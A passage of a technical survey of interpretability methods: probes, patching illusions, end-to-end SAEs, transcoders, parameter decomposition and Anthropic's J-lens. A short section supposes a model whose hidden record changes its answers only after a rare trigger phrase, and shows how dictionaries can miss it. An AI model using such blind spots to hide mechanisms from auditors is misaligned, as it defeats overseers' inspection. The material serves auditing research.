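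Removing the latents also did not make the model honest. In one test at the 16-latent size, 90 answers changed, and 86 of them went from "True" to "False", regardless of the correct answer. The latents evidently push the model toward saying "True", so the model does use them, but not in the way someone who had labeled them "truth" would have expected.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied when information becomes usable during training by testing six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. By step 1,000 in every model, a linear probe could almost perfectly read the variable that determined the right answer. Xun then pushed activations along the probe's direction. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, this had no more effect on the answer than pushing along random directions. In four others it moved the answer the wrong way,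 and in one it helped.

Representations hardly ever become causal in these data, despite the subtitle "Readable Before They Become Causal". Only one of 48 tests passed the threshold, and about two would pass by chance, so that success means little. The early decoding is also less impressive than it sounds, because the largest models' own answers were close to chance at step 1,000. The probe was probably detecting something obvious in the wording of the prompt.

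A null result from steering along a probe's direction doesn't establish that the model doesn't use the information, because the best direction for reading a property can differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *h* = (*z* + *n*, *n*), where *z* is the property and *n* is unrelated. A probe can recover *z* exactly with the weights (1, −1), since (*z* + *n*) − *n* = *z*. If the model's output is the sum of the two coordinates, *z* + 2*n*, then it depends on *z*. But steering along (1, −1) adds one to the first coordinate and subtracts one from the second, so the output doesn't change. Xun steered along the probe's direction to test whether directions that are good for reading are also good for control, and mostly they weren't. That result leaves open whether the models used the variable in some other way.

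Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoided this problem by steering toward activations that the model actually produces. They studied entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures the spread of a model's next-token predictions. They grouped activations from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the entropy of the prediction the model was about to make, then averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from confident to uncertain, so the model appeared to track its own uncertainty. They then steered activations toward different points on the curve. The target entropies covered a range of 0.93 nats, but the actual entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text.

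The same method did work for a related quantity, surprise, which is −log *p* for the token that has just arrived. Steering toward high-surprise activations made the model's next predictions more uncertain, by roughly the expected amount. This makes the null result for entropy more convincing, because the method can detect use. However, the two tests weren't quite the same, because the researchers steered more strongly in the entropy test but edited only layers 4 to 20, compared with layers 0 to 39 in the surprise test.

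### Where inert information comes from

Some inert information is a by-product. To predict the next token, a model computes a probability for every candidate, and the entropy of the prediction is a function of those probabilities. Activations that contain the information needed for the prediction therefore also contain its entropy, whether or not anything uses it. This may fully explain the entropy curve in Llama. The tense information that Ravichander and colleagues found came largely from the embeddings, which had acquired it during earlier training for other purposes.

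Other information is decodable because it correlates with something the model does use. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that a probe with 85% accuracy on grammatical category may be detecting which word it is. They reversed the usual procedure, predicting the activation from a list of known properties and measuring how much worse the prediction became without each one. If leaving out grammatical category makes no difference when word identity is on the list, the activation contains no further information about grammatical category. In the text and speech models they tested, syntax did contribute something beyond word identity. Like probing, though, this method measures what activations contain, and it can't show what the model uses because it involves no intervention.

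A third source is residue, the results of finished steps that stay in the residual stream. Likely examples are the phrase boundaries in BERT's final layers and the counts in the vision transformer's object tokens once the CLS token contains the answer.

Finally, a model may store information at one token for attention to move to a later one. Information about the topic of a reply may have no effect on the prediction at the token where it is stored but a large effect on the prediction fifty tokens later. It would seem unused if we measured only its effect on the first prediction.

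Information that the model doesn't use can still be useful to an auditor. A probe that detects false statements can serve as a warning even if the model's answer depends on something else that usually accompanies falsehood. The risk is that, on unusual inputs, one may occur without the other. Xun draws a similar distinction between using probes as sensors, which requires only that the information be decodable, and using them to control the model.

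### How a verdict of "inert" can be wrong

Redundancy is the most common reason to doubt a finding that a model represents information without using it. Suppose a model stores the same yes-or-no fact in two places, *u* and *v*, and its output is "*u* or *v*". When the fact is true, both are 1 and the output is 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is still 1. A researcher who removes one component at a time will conclude that neither is used, even though removing both changes the output to 0.

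The reverse edit gives the right answer here, because when the fact is false and *u* and *v* are both 0, setting either one to 1 changes the output. (If the output were "*u* and *v*", removal would reveal the use and insertion would hide it.) Trying both edits therefore helps, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a model may have more than two copies, or copies that it uses only when the others fail. Testing every combination isn't practical either, since an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs of them and many more groups of three.

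Redundancy is common in trained networks. McGrath and colleagues found that when one component of a language model is disabled, others that normally do little can take over its function. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information at one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, later layers recovered most of it. Probes at those later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the information may never have been removed, since the procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports features that a model uses even though each unit that tracks them is redundant.

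The effect may also appear later than the researchers look. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama an open question, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. After the model had answered, they replaced what it had stored at the tokens of the user's message with values from a prompt that named haggis. They then had it judge whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Because its stored topic no longer matched its answer, the model could wrongly report that the beginning wasn't its own. A researcher who stopped measuring at the end of the answer would have missed this error, which occurred in all eight subject areas they tried, though not at every point of intervention.

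In the same study, information about surprise matters for one output but not for another. When Asvin G. and Lindsey restricted the edit to directions that represent entropy and surprise, the model's verdict about its answer stayed the same. When they edited everything except those directions, the full effect returned. Surprise therefore affects how confident the model's predictions are but apparently plays no part in this judgment. Calling it "used" or "inert" without naming the output would be misleading.

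The measured effect also depends on the type of edit. On the activation plateaus described earlier, small changes have no effect even along directions where larger ones would. Removing a latent and steering with it can also give opposite results. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network in which some pairs of features point in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned a latent for the line that was active for only one of the two features. Removing the latent had exactly zero effect on the other feature, because the latent was never active when that feature was present. But steering activations in the direction opposite to the latent's changed that feature strongly and specifically.

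These errors all make the functional aim harder to achieve than it looks. An explanation that leaves out whatever fails a single test may omit both copies of something important, because each can fail that test.

### How a verdict of "used" can be wrong

A big enough edit will change any model's output, so a changed output alone is not evidence that the model normally uses what the edit changed. This is why Elazar and colleagues compared each deletion with a random one, and why Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" after their deletions. These controls catch edits that break the model, but not edits that produce the behavior the researcher expected through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

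Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens with activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher thinks that the direction *v* (a vector of length 1) holds the city. To test this, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt but sets the activation's component along *v* to its value from the Eiffel Tower prompt:

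*h*patched = *h*Rome + (*v* · *h*Paris − *v* · *h*Rome) *v*

If the model now says "Paris", it is natural to conclude that *v* holds the city. But *v* could instead be a mixture of two unrelated directions. One differs between the prompts but is disconnected, meaning that no later part of the model reads it. The other can change the output but has the same value on both prompts, so it plays no part in telling them apart. Makelov and colleagues call this second direction dormant. (Whether some rare input would activate it is a separate question.)

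A two-coordinate case shows the arithmetic. Let the first coordinate be disconnected and the second dormant, and let the model say "Paris" if the second coordinate is 1. The Eiffel Tower prompt gives (1, 0) and the Colosseum prompt gives (−1, 0). (In this toy case, the model gets the city from some other component, and this one has no say.) The researcher patches along *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The components along *v* are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 · *v* = (1, 1) to the Colosseum activation:

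(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1 and the model outputs "Paris", even though both prompts set that coordinate to 0. The patch used the difference between the prompts in the disconnected coordinate to change the dormant coordinate, which affects the output. Patching along either coordinate alone would not have changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found real cases of the illusion. In one task, a sentence names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to finish the sentence with the other. They used optimization to find a direction inside an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching it changed the model's answers, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are prone to the illusion because they have many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. In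 GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from its output.

The same mechanism may explain why researchers can often change a model's output about a landmark by slightly changing one layer's weights, even when other tests suggest that the relevant fact isn't stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are roughly equivalent to patches along one direction, so they too can work by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

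Wu and colleagues argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argue that the illusions seen in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can also describe the same numbers as two directions in the component that both encode the city and both affect the output, but whose effects normally cancel. In the example, these are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The Eiffel Tower prompt raises both, and one pushes toward "Paris" while the other pushes back equally hard. On this description, the patch found something real and only disturbed the balance. Makelov and colleagues reply that their results would then imply such perfectly cancelling pairs in nearly every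 MLP layer that lies between two communicating components, which they find implausible. That seems right as a claim about how training built the model, but the two descriptions are equivalent for predicting the effect of a particular edit. They suggest different answers about whether the component helps to produce the model's *ordinary* behavior, but in the example it doesn't under either description.

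To guard against the illusion, auditors can delete the part of *v* that later layers can't read and patch again. In the example, this leaves the dormant coordinate, and the effect vanishes. Wu and colleagues' objection applies here, because such a check may also reject some good explanations. Auditors can also look at how the component along the patched direction varies with the rest of the activation. In the example, the components along *v* and at right angles to it always rise and fall together, so changing only one creates a combination that never occurs naturally. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching experiments partly on the grounds that its method looks for subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible.

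The simplest precaution is to patch the residual stream instead of the inside of an MLP layer. Every later layer reads from the stream, so fewer of its directions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in the stream that encodes the order of the names in the same task. A change in the final answer wasn't enough to distinguish it from the illusory direction, so they accepted it only after further experiments confirmed its role in the model's computation.

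## Methods trained to preserve behaviour instead of activations

Researchers usually train a dictionary first, then run interventions to find out whether the model uses what the dictionary describes. Some have instead included the dictionary's effect on the model in the training loss, so that the dictionary is less likely to include anything the model doesn't use.

### Training a dictionary on the model's outputs

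An ordinary SAE lowers its loss by recovering variance, whether or not the model uses it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, kept the penalty on activity but replaced the reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the model's original predictions *p* and its predictions *q* with *ĥ* patched in:

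ordinary loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + φ · (sum of latent strengths)

end-to-end loss = KL(*q*, *p*) + φ · (sum of latent strengths)

Here φ sets the price of activity. The model's own weights stay frozen, so training changes only the SAE.

The end-to-end loss doesn't restrict how the later layers arrive at the right prediction. Suppose they output the sum of two coordinates, the second of which is always 0 in the ordinary model. If the activation (2, 0) is reconstructed as (0, 2), the output is the same and the KL divergence is zero, but the output now comes from a coordinate the model never uses. Patching can mislead researchers in a similar way, by activating a dormant direction.

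To make this less likely, Braun and colleagues trained a second version that also has to match the activations at later layers:

downstream loss = end-to-end loss + β · Σ ‖*h*ₖ − *ĥ*ₖ‖², summed over later layers *k*

In the example, the residual stream would carry the misplaced 2 into the next layer, where the new term would penalize it. The same term penalizes the SAE for leaving out information that later layers carry but don't use. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore lead the SAE to learn less important latents. Training with this term is a compromise between explaining what the model uses and explaining everything it represents.

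They tested all three losses on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 46,080 entries. These three SAEs, from the middle of the model, do roughly equal damage to its predictions:

| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needed 40% as many active latents as the ordinary one. The downstream SAE needed slightly more than half as many, but it did less damage. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The extra computation doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because ordinary SAEs barely improved with a larger dictionary or twice the data. On an automated test, the downstream SAE's latents were about as interpretable as ordinary ones when similar numbers were active. Much of what an ordinary SAE describes on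 each token therefore does little for the model's predictions, at least in a small model on web text.

The worry about different routes was justified. With the pure end-to-end SAE in place, the model predicted about as well as with the ordinary SAE, but its activations at every later layer were much further from the originals. The downstream version kept the later activations nearly as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE did. Pure end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starts also learned quite different directions, while the other two versions were more consistent. Many dictionaries can produce the right predictions, so the predictions alone don't determine which one describes the model.

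### Choosing latents by their gradients

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found a way to include the effect on the output with less compute. They first disturbed activations in random directions and found that the size of a disturbance was only weakly related to the change in the model's loss. Disturbances of the same size could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction. The gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the activation) predicted the effect much better, especially for small disturbances and in later layers.

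They then changed how an SAE chooses its active latents. A common design, called TopK, keeps the *k* latents with the greatest strengths. Olmo and colleagues kept the *k* with the highest scores:

score = *f*ᵢ · (1 + β |*d*ᵢ · *g*|)

Here *f*ᵢ is the latent's strength, *d*ᵢ its direction and *g* the gradient of the loss. They set β to 100,000, but the slope along a typical latent was only about 0.00002, so the product of the two is about 2. A latent with strength 3 and that slope scores 9, so it ranks above a latent with strength 5 and no slope. Training still minimizes the ordinary reconstruction error, but the SAE must do so mostly with latents that affect the output.

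In GPT-2 Small, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the model's loss slightly less. The difference was larger in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues listed the tokens its direction most promotes, added the direction to the activation, and measured how much more likely those tokens became. The average increase was more than five times that for TopK latents, mainly because fewer latents had no effect. Three human raters found the two kinds of latent similarly interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less interpretable.

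Like other measures based on small changes, the gradient can mislead on activation plateaus. It also depends on the actual next token, because the loss does. The same activation can therefore get different explanations depending on how the text continues, which is a drawback if the explanation is meant to describe the model's state before that token.

### Modeling what a layer computes

An SAE describes the activation at one point. Researchers can place SAEs before and after an MLP to learn how it turns one activation into the next. But the MLP's neurons are nonlinear, so the influence of an early latent on a later one depends on everything else in the input.

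A transcoder replaces the MLP itself. It is built like an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

MLP(*h*) ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

This makes connections between layers simple. Let *e*ⱼ be the direction that latent *j* in a later transcoder reads. The direct contribution of an earlier latent *i* to its input is

*f*ᵢ · (*d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ)

The strength *f*ᵢ depends on the text, but *d*ᵢ · *e*ⱼ is a fixed number that researchers can compute once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders for language models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders performed at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, interpretability and faithfulness to the model.

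Anthropic researchers extended this approach in 2025 with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. The latents active on a prompt, together with error nodes, become nodes in an attribution graph. A person can then trace influence from the prompt's words to the model's answer.

An attribution graph describes one prompt and leaves out much of the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) points out that nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, because the graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them. Cross-layer transcoders can also make a computation look shorter than it is. If a model computes B from A and then C from B, a latent that detects A can write both B and C, and the graph will then show C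 coming directly from A. Researchers have seen this happen with cross-layer transcoders in a toy model built from Boolean logic.

### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, showed that even a transcoder for a single layer can get the right outputs in the wrong way. The toy model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

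*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

Most inputs are zero and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the model's own solution, with one latent for each neuron. Olah then repeated a single data point, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up about 5% of the training data. This time the transcoder learned an extra latent that detects *p* and writes *p*, although the model has no such unit.

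The sparsity penalty causes this, because computing the output on *p* the way the model does takes three active latents, while memorizing it takes only one. Both mechanisms give the right output on *p*, but they respond differently when the input changes. If the first number rises slightly above 1, only the first output should rise, but the memorizing latent raises all three.

These reactions are the entries of the derivative *J*, so Olah tried adding a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's derivative and the model's:

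penalty = ‖*J*model − *J*transcoder‖²

This removed the memorizing latent, although the latents for the three numbers in *p* were still slightly distorted. The penalty may not work as well in real models, where superposition probably adds small entries to *J* that an explanation shouldn't have to reproduce. A transcoder can also get around it by adding latents that have steep slopes but are barely active.

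Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as software licenses and famous quotations, so the conditions for this failure are common. Language models probably memorize some of these passages too. An auditor who finds a latent for one license can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the model has also memorized it or only the transcoder has.

Olah thinks researchers, including himself, underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE's latents only have to describe what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder's are supposed to describe how the model computes. That description can be false even when every latent is interpretable and every output is accurate.

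Training transcoders on the model's final predictions gives them more room to go wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for a small model with four layers, replacing all four MLPs at once. In one version, each transcoder received the input that the original model would have produced. In the other, it received the input as altered by the earlier transcoders, errors included. A transcoder that truly did the same job as its MLP should cope with either. The table gives the increase in the model's loss, in nats, and its last row is for the method described below, which splits the model's weights:

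| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Weight decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. Those that received earlier errors had apparently learned to correct them, which the original MLPs don't do. An auditor who tested the transcoders only under their training conditions would have rated them highly.

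### Splitting the weights

Some researchers think the problem is decomposing activations at all. According to *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the research organization Apollo Research, methods that study each layer's activations in isolation seem likely to find features that explain the statistics of the activations instead of the features the model's computations use.

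Lucius Bushnaq's example is a model that represents a thousand animals using fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some later parts of the model read which animal it is, and others read the attributes. Two attributes are enough to show the problem. Let the activation for "elephant" be (5, 1), for size 5 and furriness 1. A dictionary can rebuild this with an elephant latent at strength 1, or with a size latent at 5 and a furriness latent at 1. But if it includes everything the later layers read, with the correct strengths, the sum is

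1 · (5, 1) + 5 · (1, 0) + 1 · (0, 1) = (10, 2)

This is twice the actual activation, so the SAE has to leave something out. The sparsity penalty favors keeping the elephant and dropping the attributes. Later layers still read the size, but it has no latent of its own. End-to-end training doesn't remove this problem, because the SAE still has to express the activation as a single sum.

Parameter decomposition avoids the problem by splitting the model's weights into parts. Two parts can read the same activation in different ways, one for the animal and one for its size, without any double counting. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach with three demands:

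- *Faithful*: the components add up to the model's original weights.
- *Minimal*: the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- *Simple*: each component is as simple as possible.

All three are necessary. Treating the whole model as a single component would be perfectly faithful and use only one component per input, but it would explain nothing.

Early work tested parameter decomposition on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The method could recover mechanisms that were in superposition or that didn't line up with single neurons, attention heads or layers. But Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explain that the first version needed too much computing power and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical, and they present a replacement in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*.

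The 2026 version works on a real, though small, language model. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a matrix that measures how far the activation extends along *v* and writes a proportional amount along *u*. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A separate network estimates each term's importance on each token, from 0 to 1. If a term's importance is 0, removing all or part of it should not change the model's predictions.

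Bushnaq and colleagues also require the model's predictions to stay intact whichever combination of unimportant components is removed. If they only tested removing all of them together, training could produce a decomposition with one component for each training text, which gives the right output on that text while all the others count as unimportant. This decomposition would pass the test, but it would be a lookup table with no relation to how the model works. It fails when some of the unimportant components stay in, because they interfere with the output. Testing every combination is impossible, so they test random ones and also search for the combinations that do the most damage.

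Their four-layer model has 67 million parameters. The decomposition uses about 10,000 components, of which 205 are important on an average token. Many have a recognizable role. Some in the attention layers are spread over several heads, so methods that study one head at a time would split them up. In one test, the researchers edited a single component by hand to make the model complete emoticons with "o", as in ":o". This worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples did it with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favorable case.

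Keeping only the important components raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about where it was after 8–12% of training. The search for damaging combinations also succeeds if it runs long enough. The KL divergence rises from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant components matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because an extensive search can exploit interference that never matters in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

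The components also vary between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each direction with its closest counterpart from another run and averaged the cosine similarities. Their method scored about 0.5. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained to match each layer's output but only 0.44 when trained on the model's predictions. Like the earlier result for end-to-end SAEs, this indicates that methods trained on behavior alone tend to be less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may not have a single correct decomposition, in which case some disagreement is harmless.

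When Bushnaq and colleagues announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) gives reason for doubt. It reports tests of their method on GPT-2 Small (about 124 million parameters) and two larger models, where its interpretability score was close to chance. Adding a training signal from inside the model raised the score on all three models, but the gains on other tests were mixed. Braun and colleagues had likewise found that their SAEs worked better when training included the activations at later layers. Both improvements relied on some of the activation matching that these methods were meant to avoid.

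### What a latent responds to and what it does

Even with a good dictionary, an auditor may want to sum up each latent's function in a phrase, such as "makes the model talk about France". Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether latents have such fixed effects. They used three kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they collected up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it in each one, and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens:

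effect = scores(*ĥ* without the latent) − scores(*ĥ*)

Removing a latent moves the activation in the same direction, −*d*ᵢ, in every context. The later layers process that change together with the rest of the context, so its effect on the output can vary. Hoang and colleagues checked whether a latent's effects pointed the same way, fell into a few groups, or followed no simple pattern.

They first looked at latents that are active when the model carries out an operation on its prompt, such as copying a word or applying a made-up rule. These latents clearly matter, since on one task removing nine of them cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. But of the 239 latents selected across all the tasks and SAEs, only three had effects that pointed in a single direction. Most of the others had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of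 the patterns. This makes sense for copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different tokens.

Hoang and colleagues found that even latents for facts rarely had effects in a single direction. They selected latents that help control which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 with enough data to classify, only 25 had effects in a single direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the kind of SAE, had effects confined mostly to a few directions.

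The exact counts depend on the thresholds the researchers chose and come from one layer of one model. Many latents didn't fit any category, perhaps partly because the number of contexts was small. Still, the results show that a latent can have a clear label and a large effect without having the same effect each time. This limits what the steering test by Olmo and colleagues can measure, because it counts increases in a fixed list of tokens. A latent that copies whatever word came earlier could score badly even if the model relies on it. A researcher would have to describe the operation such a latent performs, because no list of favored words would be right.

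### The cost of defining function in advance

In all these methods, what counts as function depends on the training text and the output to be matched. Suppose a model records whether the user is a government employee, but this affects its answers only after a certain rare phrase. If the training text doesn't contain the phrase, an end-to-end SAE can drop the record without changing any prediction, and dropping it lowers the penalty on activity. Training an ordinary SAE gives at least some incentive to keep the record, because leaving it out increases the reconstruction error.

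Braun and colleagues found a milder case in GPT-2 Small. The ordinary SAE reconstructs one direction well and the downstream version doesn't, but that direction has little effect on predictions. This is the intended result on the text they used. An auditor also has to consider other text, where the direction might matter more, and can't recover from the dictionary what training left out.

Parameter decomposition loses less. Its components and the remainder Δ add up to the original weights, so they must still contain the mechanism that responds to the rare phrase. But the model can do without that mechanism on every training input, so the method would rate it as unimportant, and nobody would have a reason to label it. Adding the phrase to the training text would solve the problem for either method, but an auditor who knew the phrase could simply type it into the model.

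## What a model can report, and how little of the variance it takes up

A dictionary trained on a model's predictions counts anything that affects them as function, from the placement of a comma to a plan. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers looked for a narrower category, *reportable* information, which a model could put into words if asked. They found that the reportable part of an activation holds little of the variance but controls much of the model's silent reasoning. They also found that models use a good deal of information that isn't in reportable form at the time. The paper's title borrows from a theory of human consciousness, but the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

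### The Jacobian lens

Their tool, the Jacobian lens (or J-lens), starts from a derivative. A small push on an activation at one token changes the model's final-layer activations at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these derivatives. For each layer, the researchers computed an average:

*J̄* = E[∂*h*final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

The average covers every token *t* that could receive the push, every token *t*′ from *t* onward, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.

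On a single prompt, the derivative mixes a concept's general link to its own name with effects specific to that prompt. A push toward "spider" might raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs, or of "cobweb" in a story about a cellar. Such effects differ between prompts and mostly cancel out in the average, while the tendency to say "spider" sooner or later recurs and remains. Averaging therefore hides effects that depend on context, which was a weakness in Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues' ranking of directions but is the aim here. A thousand passages is more than necessary, since a lens built from ten already beat the older lenses.

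To read an activation *h*, the researchers treat *J̄h* as if it were the final activation. They apply the model's usual rescaling step and its final matrix *W*, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = *W* · norm(*J̄h*)

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model copied an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2, the list included "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

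An older tool, the logit lens, applies the final matrix directly to *h*. This works in late layers, but earlier layers use different coordinates, so the result is often noise. The tuned lens, also older, fits a map from each layer to the model's final prediction, and it tends to skip past "spider" to the answer. Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, explains why a derivative does better. A fitted map picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept, including things that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off that further processing. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found the steps more reliably than either older lens.

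It doesn't work at every depth. In about the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they just give the next token. The results below mostly concern the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

### J-space and its share of the variance

Each row of *WJ̄* is a direction in activation space that goes with one token, and the researchers call it a J-lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so these vectors can together span the entire residual stream. Without a further condition, every activation would count as completely reportable. The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, and no negative amounts:

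*h* ≈ *c*₁*v*₁ + … + *c*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *c* ≥ 0 and *k* usually at most 25

J-space is the set of all points that a sum of this kind can reach. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, and the remainder is the activation minus that point. A search algorithm approximates the component. A word can be in J-space without the model being about to say it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that what happens in J-space also differs from the reasoning that models write out, because it takes place silently in the activations.

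To find the limit of 25, the researchers kept adding J-lens vectors to the sum until the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random direction would. For a typical token at the middle layers, this happened at about 25 vectors. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. In their invited commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) thought the number seemed high compared with human working memory and suspected redundancy. Later tests supported them. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were among the lens's top 25 at any comma, even counting all the middle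 layers together, and only one or two were at a single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list of 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category, which the lens could only show as many individual animals.

Vectors for single concepts also lie mostly outside J-space. To get a concept's vector, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best 16 J-lens vectors accounted for a median of 6–7% of the concept vector.

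These figures are shares of plain variance, so they depend on what else the activation contains. In a layer where massive activations put nearly all the variance in one direction, J-space would have a tiny share regardless of its importance. The figure for concept vectors is less affected by this, because subtracting the average removes most of what the prompts have in common.

To see what makes up the other 90% of the variance, the researchers checked which SAE latents point along J-space. Only a small fraction do, and most of the others represent low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

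### Swapping and clamping

To find out whether J-space controls what a model reports, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It said soccer. They then ran the prompt again and exchanged the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in the activation. With *V* = [*v*soccer *v*rugby], the edit is

*c* = *V*⁺*h*,  *h* → *h* + *V*(*c*swapped − *c*)

Here *V*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *V*, gives the two amounts. The edit swaps them, so 3 and 0 become 0 and 3, and leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. After the swap, the model said it had thought of rugby.

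This alone isn't very surprising, because the researchers had picked the vectors for their effect on the output. A better test is to see whether another part of the concept's representation would have worked just as well, so they split each concept vector into its J-space component and the remainder, scaled both to the same size, and repeated the swaps.

| Swapped part | New item among the model's top five outputs |
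|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector (6–7% of its variance) | 59% |
| Remainder (about 93%) | 5% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% |

Scaling the two parts to the same length favors J-space, because a component with 6.5% of the variance is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The table therefore compares their effects per unit of length. A second experiment largely resolves this concern. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added one of the two parts, and asked what it noticed. The J-space component produced correct reports almost as often as the J-lens vectors did. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

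The last row of the table tests where the remainder's small effect comes from. Later layers could recognize "rugby" from the remainder and write it into J-space themselves. To block this, the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates, resetting them at every layer and token to their values from the unedited run. The effect disappeared. (Clamping also keeps "soccer" in place, so the remainder may have had another route to the output that was too weak to compete.)

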